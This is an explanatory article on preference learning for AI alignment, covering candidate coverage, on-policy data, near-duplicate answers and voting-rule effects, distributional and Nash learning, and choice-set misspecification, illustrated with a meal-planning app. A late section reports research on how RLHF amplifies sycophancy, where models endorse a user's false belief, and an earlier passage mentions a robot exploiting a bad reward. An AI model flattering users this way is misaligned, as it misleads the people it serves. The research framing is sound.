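By the same arithmetic, if the judge wrongly labelled 4% of answers as traditional, measured coverage would be 15% even with no traditional answers at all. But a constant error rate of that size couldn't explain the rise to 60%.

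### Training on answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues tested whether coverage affects what a system learns by running training experiments with prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots about values and controversial topics. They compared three sources of candidate answers: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and diverse sets from the same Llama model. From each set of four, a GPT-4o judge chose the answer that best fitted a target value, such as traditional values.

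They then used four methods to move two Llama models towards that value:

- Prompt steering put ten chosen answers into the model's instructions.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, continued from the fine-tuned model.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, also continued from the fine-tuned model. It rewarded new answers that the judge preferred to a candidate from the dataset.

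The judge compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means no movement towards the target value. For the larger Llama model, switching from the 21 models' answers to one model's diverse sets changed the win rates as follows:

| Method | Traditional | Secular-rational | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 51.6% → 58.5% | 50.4% → 56.2% | 52.3% → 53.0% | 56.2% → 86.2% |
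| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% → 70.8% | 50.6% → 55.3% | 60.0% → 78.4% | 53.6% → 70.3% |
| DPO | 52.9% → 81.6% | 51.9% → 64.0% | 60.0% → 85.2% | 61.5% → 87.1% |
| GRPO | 58.9% → 79.4% | 50.0% → 54.6% | 60.0% → 88.4% | 50.1% → 63.7% |

Diverse candidates helped even with the values that the models already favoured. This makes sense, because a choice among four secular answers reveals little about whether a person prefers or dislikes secular answers. The ordinary candidates were still of some use, since three of the methods reached 60% for survival values with them. One exception to the general improvement was the smaller Llama model with prompt steering towards survival values, where the win rate fell from 49.4% to 42.8% with diverse candidates.

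The GRPO results are harder to interpret because the training settings varied. The penalty that kept each model close to its starting point was often weaker for the diverse candidates. With ordinary candidates and a weak penalty, some models ended up answering "no" to almost everything. For secular-rational and self-expression values in the larger model, the penalty was the same throughout, and diverse candidates still did better, by about 5 and 14 percentage points respectively.

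The experiments have two broader limits. They cover only two dimensions, chosen because people were known to differ on them, and a language model both made all the choices and measured success. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it scored 85.8% on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival one. Using the same judge throughout is reasonable for testing whether a preference can be learned from a given set of candidates. But this judge chose only by the target value, while a real person would also care whether an answer was useful. The win rates therefore don't measure how much more people would like the adapted models.

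### The case for candidates from the current system

Diverse candidates have a drawback. People will make only a limited number of choices, and asking them to choose between two answers the system would never give leaves fewer choices about its real behaviour.

Variety can even make the learned preferences worse. The straight-line learner ranked the mild dishes correctly when it was trained only on heat 1, 2 and 3. If the menu also includes heat 7, 8 and 9, with every pair equally common, the best-fitting slope is zero, and the learner no longer ranks any mild dish above another.

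Chatbot developers generally assume that the best candidate answers come from the system they are training or a closely related one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls such data on-policy. Different models write in different ways, so comparing a system's own answers tells developers more about the differences that training will amplify. Lambert cites research supporting this practice and notes that early versions of Claude and Llama 2 went through several rounds of RLHF, but he also writes that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented".

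*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also offers some theoretical support. It analyses a system that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. In each round, the system draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference policy. A person picks the better one, and the learner refits its estimate of the person's preferences. The next policy is the one that would be best if that estimate were exactly right. This is called greedy sampling because the system never deliberately tries answers it is unsure about.

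They prove that regret, here the total shortfall compared with the best policy under the same penalty, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies that logarithm by 1.5. An earlier guarantee for general preferences grew with the square root of the number of rounds, so the same increase would multiply that bound by 10.

Greedy sampling works here because the penalty limits how far any optimal policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$ satisfy

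$$e^{-\eta}\le\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\le e^{\eta}$$

for every prompt $x$ and answer $a$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\eta=1$, an answer that the reference policy gives 0.1% of the time can rise to at most 0.27%. Drawing one answer in each pair from the reference policy therefore covers everything that the best policy might do. With $\eta=5$ the same answer could rise to 15%, but the bound on regret also contains the factor $e^{\eta}$, which is then 148.

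The proof assumes that the true preferences are among those the learner can represent, which rules out the straight-line problem. It also compares the system only with policies that can give exactly the same answers as the reference policy. If the reference policy never suggests a vegetarian curry, neither do those policies, so failing to learn that the household would love one adds no regret. The theorem doesn't cover drawing both answers from the current policy. In the experiments, which were small simulations with six possible answers, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods that deliberately explore.

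Wu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for datasets collected in advance, and it depends explicitly on coverage. The number of comparisons required is proportional to the largest ratio between how often the reference policy would produce a pair of answers and how often the dataset contains that pair. If the dataset lacks a pair that the reference policy would produce, the ratio is infinite, and no finite number of comparisons is enough for the guarantee to hold.

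Candidates from the current system don't always correct a bad reward, even after that reward has led the system to new behavior. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten attempts from the latest robot controller, compared them with each other and with the old attempts, and updated both the reward model and the controller. After 50 rounds, the robot still performed badly, even though the reward model continued to predict choices well.

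So the choice depends on the reference distribution. If the system will stay close to its current behaviour, most comparisons should come from that behaviour. If developers want it to serve people its current answers don't suit, they need candidates it would rarely produce by itself. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Each conversation started with three answers written to be diverse and one default answer.

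### Auditing coverage

A team can check for missing contrasts before paying anyone to make choices. In the meal-planning app, the audit would go as follows.

1. **Name the dimensions.** The team lists what the household might care about, such as chilli, meat, price and cooking time, before looking at the suggestions. Otherwise the list will tend to include only what the language model already varies. It also helps to ask people what is missing. In a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants who liked none of the answers to describe a better one.

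2. **Label a sample.** The team generates a few hundred menus exactly as the app would show them, and labels every dinner on every dimension. A language model can do most of this, but people should label some of the same dinners to estimate its error rate, especially for rare features. Even a few false positives can make an absent feature look merely uncommon.

3. **Count the menus that contain a contrast.** What matters is how many menus offer both a meat dish and a vegetarian one, since a menu with two meat dishes reveals nothing about meat. The team also needs to check each pair of dimensions for menus that separate them, such as a meat curry against a vegetarian curry. If none of 300 menus does, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If 2% do and the team plans to collect 5,000 choices, it can expect about 100 useful ones, enough for a standard error of roughly 0.2 on the meat weight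 in the earlier example.

4. **Regenerate what is missing.** The cheapest option is to ask for two dinners that differ, and the next is to name the difference, for instance by requesting the same curry with and without meat. If that fails, someone can write the candidates by hand. An automatic filter can then reject menus without enough contrast. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, a test of how well language models predict the preferences of online communities, remove near-duplicates and discard any set of comments that doesn't span several levels of popularity and several kinds of sentiment. A filter like this only guarantees variety in what it measures, so the team should label the new menus again. If all the vegetarian curries turn out to be cheap, the audit has replaced one confusion with another.

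5. **Repeat the audit on what the trained system does.** The team lets the app choose dinners using the learned reward, and checks whether it orders combinations that were rare or absent when people made their choices. For the feeding robot, watching a few attempts would have been enough to see the spoon go behind the person's head. The remedy is to collect comparisons that include those cases and then check the behaviour again, since retraining on new comparisons may not be enough.

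## Pooling many people's choices when some candidates are near-duplicates

An audit can confirm that the menus contain the right contrasts, but not that the people choosing from them agree. So far, the meal-planning app has learned from one household at a time. Suppose the company instead fits one reward function to taps from thousands of households. Some households will disagree, and the number of similar dinners among the candidates can then change which dinner the app ranks first.

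Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a language model's answers to one question tend to cluster around a few ideas. The candidates therefore often include *near-duplicates*, such as paraphrases of one idea that differ in length or in the order of their points. Voting theorists call such candidates clones and have long known that adding one can change who wins an election.

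### Why one reward function can't fit people who disagree

With two options, a single reward difference can match any split of opinion. With three, the Bradley–Terry model imposes a restriction. The reward difference between two options equals the log-odds of preferring one to the other, so the log-odds have to add up:

$$\log\frac{P(i\succ k)}{P(k\succ i)}=\log\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}+\log\frac{P(j\succ k)}{P(k\succ j)}$$

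A group can break this rule even if every member follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the households give three dinners rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent between them. The first dinner beats the second in 88% of the first group's choices and 50% of the second group's, or 69% overall. The second dinner beats the third by the same margin. A reward function that fits both figures predicts that the first dinner beats the third 83% of the time, but the real figure is 74%.

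The ranking is clear in this example because everyone with a preference agrees on it. When people rank the options differently, even the ranking depends on how the learner balances their preferences.

Pooling choices also hides how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover a population's average rewards from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. Their proof constructs two populations whose pooled choices are the same. In one version, everyone in the first population values stew above curry by 0.69. In the second population, half the people value stew above curry by 4.61, and the other half value curry above stew by 0.65. Stew wins two-thirds of the comparisons in both populations, but its average advantage is 0.69 in the first and 1.98 in the second.

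### The fitted ranking follows the average win rate

The learner's compromise has a simple description if the generator draws both candidates in each pair independently from the same mix. Let $q(z)$ be candidate $z$'s share of that mix, and let $P(y\succ z)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $z$. Assume that the learner can give each candidate any reward it likes. When the log-loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in $r(y)$ makes no difference to it, so the derivative is zero:

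$$q(y)\sum_z q(z)\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\big]=0$$

Dividing by $q(y)$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_z q(z)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$$

The left side is the average win rate of $y$, or how often people prefer it to a candidate drawn from the generator's mix. A candidate compared with itself counts as half a win. The right side is the model's prediction of this rate, which is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every candidate. A candidate with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher fitted reward.

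Ranking options by average win rate amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that the standard fitting method in RLHF applies this rule whenever there is hidden context, assuming every pair is equally common. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is not available to the learner, such as who is choosing. The equation is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo.

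Procaccia and colleagues go beyond the ranking and give equations for the rewards themselves, including the effect of regularisation. When every pair is equally common,

$$\text{actual win rate of }y=\lambda\,r(y)+\text{predicted win rate of }y$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, rescaled for the number of candidates. The penalty doesn't change the order of the rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that if each person ranks all the candidates, an option's average win rate is its average percentile in those rankings. Adding candidates that someone dislikes raises the percentile of everything that person likes better, even though the person's opinions haven't changed.

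The derivation fails if the two candidates in a pair are not independent, because different candidates then face different opponents. The deliberately diverse sets of answers described earlier have this problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the link with the Borda count to such pairs. The fit is still a compromise that depends on the candidates, but a team can't work out the ranking from win rates alone.

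### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues constructed an example in which a near-duplicate topic changes the winner. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, write brief descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played three types of rater:

| Share of raters | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
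| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The first dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions whose topics were drawn at random from the three. The second contained another 1,000, collected after adding a fourth topic, "restaurants". The rater types and their shares stayed the same. A reward model trained on the first dataset gave romance the highest average reward, while one trained on the second gave art the highest.

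The switch is easy to reproduce by hand. As an illustration, assume that raters always choose the topic they like better and treat restaurants exactly like food. Romance then beats art 70–30, art beats food 70–30, and food beats romance 60–40. If food-like descriptions make up a share $f$ of the candidates, romance's average win rate exceeds art's by

$$0.2(1-f)-0.3f=0.2-0.5f$$

Romance outranks art only when food-like descriptions make up less than 40% of the candidates. Adding "restaurants" raises their share from 33% to 50%, so romance no longer outranks art.

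| Topic | Win rate with three topics | Win rate with restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Art | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Food | 46.7% | 47.5% |

Art gains the most from extra food descriptions because it usually beats food. Someone who wants art to win should therefore submit more food descriptions. Food can win too, so the same raters can produce any of the three winners, depending on the mix of descriptions. If half the descriptions are about romance, 40% are about food and 10% are about art, food has the highest win rate, at 53%.

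Most raters prefer romance to art, most prefer art to food, and most prefer food to romance. These majorities form a cycle, so any ranking contradicts at least one of them, and no ranking is plainly the true one. We therefore can't say that romance was the right answer and the duplicates corrupted it. The problem is that the generator's tendency to describe food in two ways determines which ranking comes out.

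Information about the strength of people's preferences could break the cycle. In a companion example with the same pattern of preferences, Procaccia and colleagues assign rewards of about 4.6, 2.3 and 0 to each rater's first, second and third choices. The average reward is then 2.5 for romance, 2.3 for art and 2.1 for food, however many duplicates there are. But these averages generally can't be worked out from pooled comparisons, and some people would object to comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

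Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward doesn't solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues note that many chatbot developers do this, and that it leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the Paris example with three topics, each topic wins one contest. Adding restaurants gives art a second win and puts it in the lead.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematics because it appears to have used only one dataset of each kind. Procaccia and colleagues averaged over 20 training runs, which reduces the randomness of training but not the randomness of the choices. Under the firm-preference assumption, the reward difference between romance and art should shift by about 0.33 between the datasets, with a standard error of about 0.17. Repeating the whole experiment would then produce the same switch about five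 times in six.

They also caution that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so sharply into topics, and that the case doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice. How often they do depends on the raters as well as the generator. If all the raters had the same tastes and followed the Bradley–Terry model, duplicates would affect only the precision of the estimates, apart from any effect of regularisation.

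### Giving similar candidates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a correction that gives a candidate less weight when others are close to it. It works as follows.

1. The team represents every candidate as a point. For text, the point can be an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts usually end up close together.
2. The team chooses an option space, a region meant to contain everything that could have been a candidate.
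3. Each candidate $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$, the fraction of the option space that is closer to $y$ than to any other candidate.
4. The learner multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both candidates, and each candidate's penalty by its own weight:

$$L_w(r)=-\sum_{y,z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

In one example, candidates sit at three corners of a square. The candidate between the other two gets a weight of 0.25, and the others get 0.375 each. If a near-duplicate appears close to one of the 0.375 corners, the pair's combined weight is 0.42. Without the correction, that corner's share of the candidates would have risen from 33% to 50%.

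The fitted ranking then follows the *weighted* average win rate, which is each candidate's win rate against opponents drawn according to $w$ instead of the generator's mix, so the weights act as a reference distribution. In the Paris example, if food and restaurants share a weight of one third, romance's win rate returns to 53.3% and art's to 50%.

The correction guarantees that if a new candidate is close enough to an existing one, adding it changes the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two near-duplicates nearly equal rewards. This assumes that every rater gives similar rewards to options that are close together, and that the dataset contains the true win rate for every pair. The bound on the change is proportional to the square root of the distance between the duplicates, so halving the bound requires a duplicate four times as close. The bound also loosens as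 regularisation weakens. The standard method lacks this guarantee even for exact copies, though a team can merge those before fitting.

In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same reward with and without restaurants, and romance still ranked first. Procaccia and colleagues used a 1,500-dimensional cube as the option space and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in it. They acknowledge that much of such a cube may not correspond to any reasonable description of Paris, so it is unclear why a description's share of the cube should determine how much influence it has. Romance also ranked first with a smaller space closer to the actual descriptions, which is reassuring, but this tests only two spaces in one example.

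The correction therefore requires the team to judge when two answers count as close, because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, its guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance and option space. An embedding might put a beef lasagne next to a lentil one, even though a vegetarian would see a large difference. It is also unclear whether food and restaurants are one topic. If the team counts them as two and gives every topic a weight of a quarter, art wins again. A sensible precaution is to settle such questions before looking at the ranking, and then to check whether a reasonable alternative would change the winner.

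### When extra copies should count

Procaccia and colleagues note that a near-duplicate can add information when there are few comparisons, and they require stable rewards only when the dataset's win rates match the true ones. Suppose 20 raters compare food with art, and 70% of them prefer art. The standard error is about 10 percentage points. If another 20 raters compare restaurants with art, combining the two sets reduces the error to about 7 points. The team can use all 40 comparisons to estimate how art fares against food, and still count food and restaurants as one topic when it calculates average win rates.

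If the app's users will really see menus that are half pasta, how a dish compares with pasta matters more than how it compares with a rare dish. The generator's mix may then be a good reference distribution, just as proposal counts can sometimes be a good prior over goals. But this argument requires evidence that the mix matches what people will encounter, and the number of ways a language model happened to phrase its suggestions is not such evidence.

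### Learning a range of scores

Instead of hiding disagreement in a single number, a learner can try to represent it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which each option gets a distribution of scores. In one version, the learner estimates a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each option, and predicts that

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

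where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, spreads each option's probability over a fixed list of scores. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden, such as the identity of the rater, affects how people judge the option. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily make it narrower.

The first test used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number for everyone. An option numbered 0.8 or above has a utility of twice its number for half the population and zero for the other half. Option 0.95 has a higher average utility than option 0.75, but half the population ranks it at the bottom, so its average win rate is only about 53%, compared with 85% for option 0.75. The standard method scored the options according to their win rates, as the theory predicts.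 Distributional learning gave wide distributions to the options on which people disagreed.

They then used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others had chosen the less harmful. They measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, with 1 meaning all of it:

| Training data | Mean-and-variance version | Categorical version |
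|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict without knowing which instruction each rater had followed. But their values are only meaningful when compared with others from the same version. A value of 0.53 means mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other, so a team with only one dataset would have trouble interpreting its result.

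The distributions can also make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 25% of the time. The categorical version did this 32% of the time when it compared answers in the usual way, but only 13% of the time when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their score distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either method, compared with 68% for the standard model. These tests scored existing answers, so they don't show how a chatbot trained on such scores would behave.

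Distributional learning doesn't remove the influence of near-duplicates, because it still fits pooled comparisons and gives common pairs more weight. The mean-and-variance version always predicts that a majority prefers the option with the higher mean, so its predicted majorities can't form a cycle. It would therefore also have to compromise when fitting the Paris raters' choices, and the compromise would depend on how many descriptions were about food. Distributional learning is more useful as a warning that the candidate mix may matter than as a correction for it.

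Once a team has that warning, it helps to know which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. The team can then decide openly how to combine the preferences of these types.

### Nash learning and the limits on lost utility

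Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats preference learning as a game between two systems and doesn't use a reward function. Each system gives an answer, and its score depends on how often people would prefer that answer to the other one. The goal of training is to find a mix of answers that no opponent can beat on average. For a fixed list of options, this gives the same result as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

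In the Paris illustration, the solution is to write about romance 40% of the time, art 20% and food 40%. Any single topic would win exactly half of its comparisons against this mix. If an exact copy of food is added, the two copies still get 40% in total, which the system can divide between them in any way. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the lottery however similar they are. For instance, if everyone very slightly preferred restaurants to food and otherwise treated them alike, the two would still get 40% in total, but all of it would go to restaurants.

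Gölz and colleagues compare Nash learning with RLHF by their *distortion*. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the utility they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with a consistency constant $\beta$. With unlimited data, Nash learning's distortion is at most

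$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If people comparing an option they value at 0 with one they value at 1 choose the worse option 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34. When there are many options and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than $D$. This is because a choice probability can't exceed 100%, so comparisons understate strong preferences. A large group that slightly prefers the other options can balance a small group that badly wants one, leaving every win rate at 50%.

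RLHF's guarantee depends much more on which pairs people compare:

| Situation | Worst case for RLHF | Worst case for Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent candidates, and training can move the system freely | At most $D^2$, about 5.5 | $D$, about 2.34 |
| Independent candidates, but the system must stay close to its starting model | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ | $D$, about 2.34 |
| Candidates in a pair depend on each other | No upper limit | $D$, about 2.34 |

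The first row holds for any mix of candidates. Duplicates can still change RLHF's winner in that case, but the new winner's average utility is at least about 18% of the best possible.

The exponential growth in the second row comes from an example in which one option is far more common in the comparisons than in the system's own output. Gölz and colleagues note that copying that option many times has the same effect, so this is a near-duplicate problem. To illustrate their construction, suppose 95% of households give lasagne a utility of 1, soup 0.22 and curry 0. The other 5% give curry 1 and the others 0. Soup's average utility is 0.21, about four times curry's, and about 70% of direct choices between the two favour soup.

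With one lasagne among the candidates, soup has a higher average win rate than curry, 42% against 29%. Now suppose the generator produces 100 nearly identical lasagnes. Because curry has a few devoted fans, it beats lasagne slightly more often than soup does, about 5.9% of the time against 5.1%. Curry's overall win rate is now 6.6% and soup's is 6.1%, so the learned reward ranks curry higher.

This would do no harm if the app were free to suggest lasagne. But if training must keep the app close to a starting model that almost never suggests lasagne, the app mostly has to choose between soup and curry. RLHF then favours curry because of comparisons with lasagne, which the app rarely suggests. Nash learning compares the app only with opponents under the same restriction, so the comparison between soup and curry matters most, and it favours soup.

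Nash learning still needs good candidates. Its guarantee covers only candidates that appear in the comparisons, and with limited data the guarantee weakens when some of them are rare. In the error bound for independent candidates, halving the rarest candidate's share means that keeping the same bound takes about four times as many people. The analysis also assumes that each pair's win rate is estimated separately. In practice, a neural network has to predict win rates for pairs that nobody compared, and if it can't represent all the win rates, the candidate mix could affect its predictions.

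The RLHF results are also worst cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons use the starting model's own answers, which is closer to how chatbot developers prefer to work. The lasagne construction doesn't apply there, because an answer the model rarely gives would also be rare in the comparisons.

### A majority for agreement, a reward against it

Disagreement can even make a learned reward lean the opposite way from a seemingly natural summary of people's preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how language models tend to endorse a user's false belief. They measure raters' bias by comparing every endorsing answer with every correcting answer, converting the endorsing answer's win rate in each pair to log-odds, and averaging the results. If a Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, the learned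 reward favours endorsement on average if and only if this bias is positive.

If no such reward fits, the rule can fail, and an appendix to the paper gives a counterexample. It can also fail in a made-up case with four answers, where E1 and E2 endorse the false belief and C1 and C2 correct it. Suppose 70% of raters rank them C2, E1, C1, E2 from best to worst, and 30% rank them E2, E1, C1, C2. Everyone presses the wrong button 1% of the time.

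Since all the raters rank E1 above C1, E1 wins that comparison 99% of the time. In each of the other three comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting answer, the endorsing answer wins about 30% of the time. The log-odds are 4.60 for the first pair and −0.83 for each of the others, so the average is +0.53, a bias towards endorsement. But when all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward has to match the average win rate across these four pairs, which is just under 48%, so the endorsing answers get an average reward 0.11 below the correcting ones. The two results have opposite signs because the one nearly unanimous comparison outweighs the other three in the average log-odds but not in the average win rate.

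Shapira and colleagues also prove that a positive bias still guarantees a reward for endorsement if the bias is large enough relative to the model's average prediction error on these pairs. The required bias can be very large when some choices are nearly unanimous. In this example, it would have to exceed about 17.

Now suppose the generator adds a paraphrase of C1, the correction that almost always loses to E1. The raters and their opinions of the four original answers stay the same, but E1 has another answer that it almost always beats. Averaged over the five answers, the learned reward is now about 0.15 higher for endorsement than for correction, and later training could amplify this difference.

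## Stating which options a person really chose among

In the comparisons discussed so far, the learner had a record of the options each person saw. Many systems also learn from purchases, or from demonstrations in which someone guides a robot through a task. These records show what the person did but not what else they could have done, so the learner has to supply the alternatives itself. It often generates them with a planner, and a wrong set of alternatives can bias the learned reward even when the rest of the model is right.

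*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes the options that learners assume a person chose from when giving several kinds of feedback. These are the two options on offer for a comparison, the points on the scale for a rating, and every possible trajectory for a demonstration, meaning every sequence of situations and actions the robot could go through. Nobody considers all of those trajectories, and many people couldn't perform most of them.

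### The list in the denominator

In the Boltzmann formula, the choice set appears only in the denominator, which sums the exponentiated rewards of every option in the set. The set a learner assumes therefore determines which rejected options count as evidence. Recent work still tends to assume a complete choice set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) sums over every available action when it interprets a demonstration, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the assumption of complete information about the choice set as a limitation of this kind of model.

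As an illustration, suppose the meal-planning app lists curry, lasagne and soup every evening, and considers two equally likely hypotheses about the household:

| Dinner | Reward if curry is the favourite | Reward if lasagne is the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 2 | 1 |
| Lasagne | 1 | 2 |
| Soup | 0 | 0 |

The household likes curry best, but it has run out of rice, so it is choosing only between lasagne and soup. It picks lasagne about 73% of the time, so over ten evenings it would typically have lasagne seven times and soup three times.

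A learner that leaves curry out of the denominator puts the probability that curry is the favourite at 76%, while one that includes it puts the probability below 0.1%. When curry is included, each choice of lasagne is 2.7 times as likely if lasagne is the favourite as if curry is, and each choice of soup is equally likely either way. No choice the household can make would raise the probability that curry is the favourite, so more evenings only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

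### Five kinds of mismatch

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging. The other is cheaper, looks dull and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

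A mismatch is easy to detect when a person does something that isn't on the robot's list of options. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. They divide the remaining cases into five classes, according to how the person's options overlap with the robot's list and whether the person had access to the best option in either set.

Freedman and colleagues tested the classes in four simulated 20-by-20 gridworlds. A robot started in one corner and had up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, with lava of varying intensity in between. The true reward depended on the lava, the goal and the number of steps. A simulated human gave the best demonstration in its own choice set, and the robot used it to infer how much lava and time mattered. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets in each gridworld, which gave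 24 cases.

The robot's conclusions were compared with those it would have reached from the correct choice set. Regret here is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so it is negative when the mistake happens to help.

| Class | The robot's assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Typical effect on the robot's belief | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only part of the person's set | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
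| A2 | All of the person's set and more | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps with the person's set | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's set and more | No | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps with the person's set | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because a robot that assumes only part of the person's set can't include an option that the person lacks.

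The median regret was zero in every class. The wrong set usually changed the robot's belief, but not enough to worsen its behaviour. The mean for B3 comes largely from rare cases of very high regret. The worst case had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half the mean of the 24 cases. The standard error of that mean is about 1.3, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of B3's average regret. It does show that a wrong choice set can occasionally lead to very high regret.

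Inference goes badly wrong when the person's choice is the worst option on the system's list. Suppose a household can make only beans or plain toast, and picks beans. If the app assumes that the options were beans, curry and lasagne, it will conclude that the household prefers beans to curry and lasagne. Adding toast to the app's list would help, because the choice would then also count as evidence that the household prefers beans to toast. In one of the gridworld cases, the human had two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the human wanted a long route through lava.

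Freedman and colleagues also built a fifth gridworld around a more realistic mistake. People often use "goal" to mean the place where a task ends, so the simulated human considered only routes that finished at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its list included a route that avoided the lava altogether but didn't finish at the goal. When the human gave a long demonstration that crossed some lava, the robot inferred that the human had rejected the lava-free route. This single route, which the human had never considered, was enough to give the robot a very inaccurate belief. The belief was also less certain than it should have been, with an entropy change of −0.614 (negative values mean underconfidence), and the regret was 0.666.

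### Why random mismatches can cancel out

The regrets for A1 and A2 in the table are equal and opposite. Freedman and colleagues prove that this symmetry can make the average regret exactly zero. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The process that produces the two choice sets is symmetric, so the person having set $X$ while the robot assumes $Y$ is just as likely as the reverse.
2. The person would choose the same option from either set.
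3. The robot updates its belief with the Boltzmann model and then maximises expected reward.

Let $R(X,c)$ be the true reward the robot gets if it assumes set $X$ and sees choice $c$. If the person has $X$ and the robot assumes $Y$, the regret is

$$R(X,c)-R(Y,c)$$

Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret but leaves $c$ the same, by the second assumption. The two cases are equally likely, so they cancel. The same argument applies to the change in entropy.

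The theorem doesn't imply that a typical mismatch is harmless, since a large loss can cancel a large gain. An experiment that averages over randomly drawn choice sets can therefore miss an effect that is large in individual cases. The theorem also excludes the most dangerous situations. In B2 and B3, the robot's set contains an option the person would have preferred, so the person would not choose the same option from both sets.

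The symmetry assumption is also unrealistic for most systems. People overlook things and have limited skills, so a learner that assumes they chose among every feasible option will nearly always assume too many options. It is much more common for a shopper to miss the dull peanuts than for a robot to miss them when the shopper doesn't. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the sets at random is unrealistic.

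### Too many options or too few

No list will be exactly right, so it would be useful to know whether to err toward one that is too large or too small. Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend a large list, because it makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Their data give little support to the argument about A2. Its mean regret of −0.04 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the apparent benefit could easily be chance. The argument about B3 is stronger, because a list that includes all the person's real options usually includes something worse than the one they chose.

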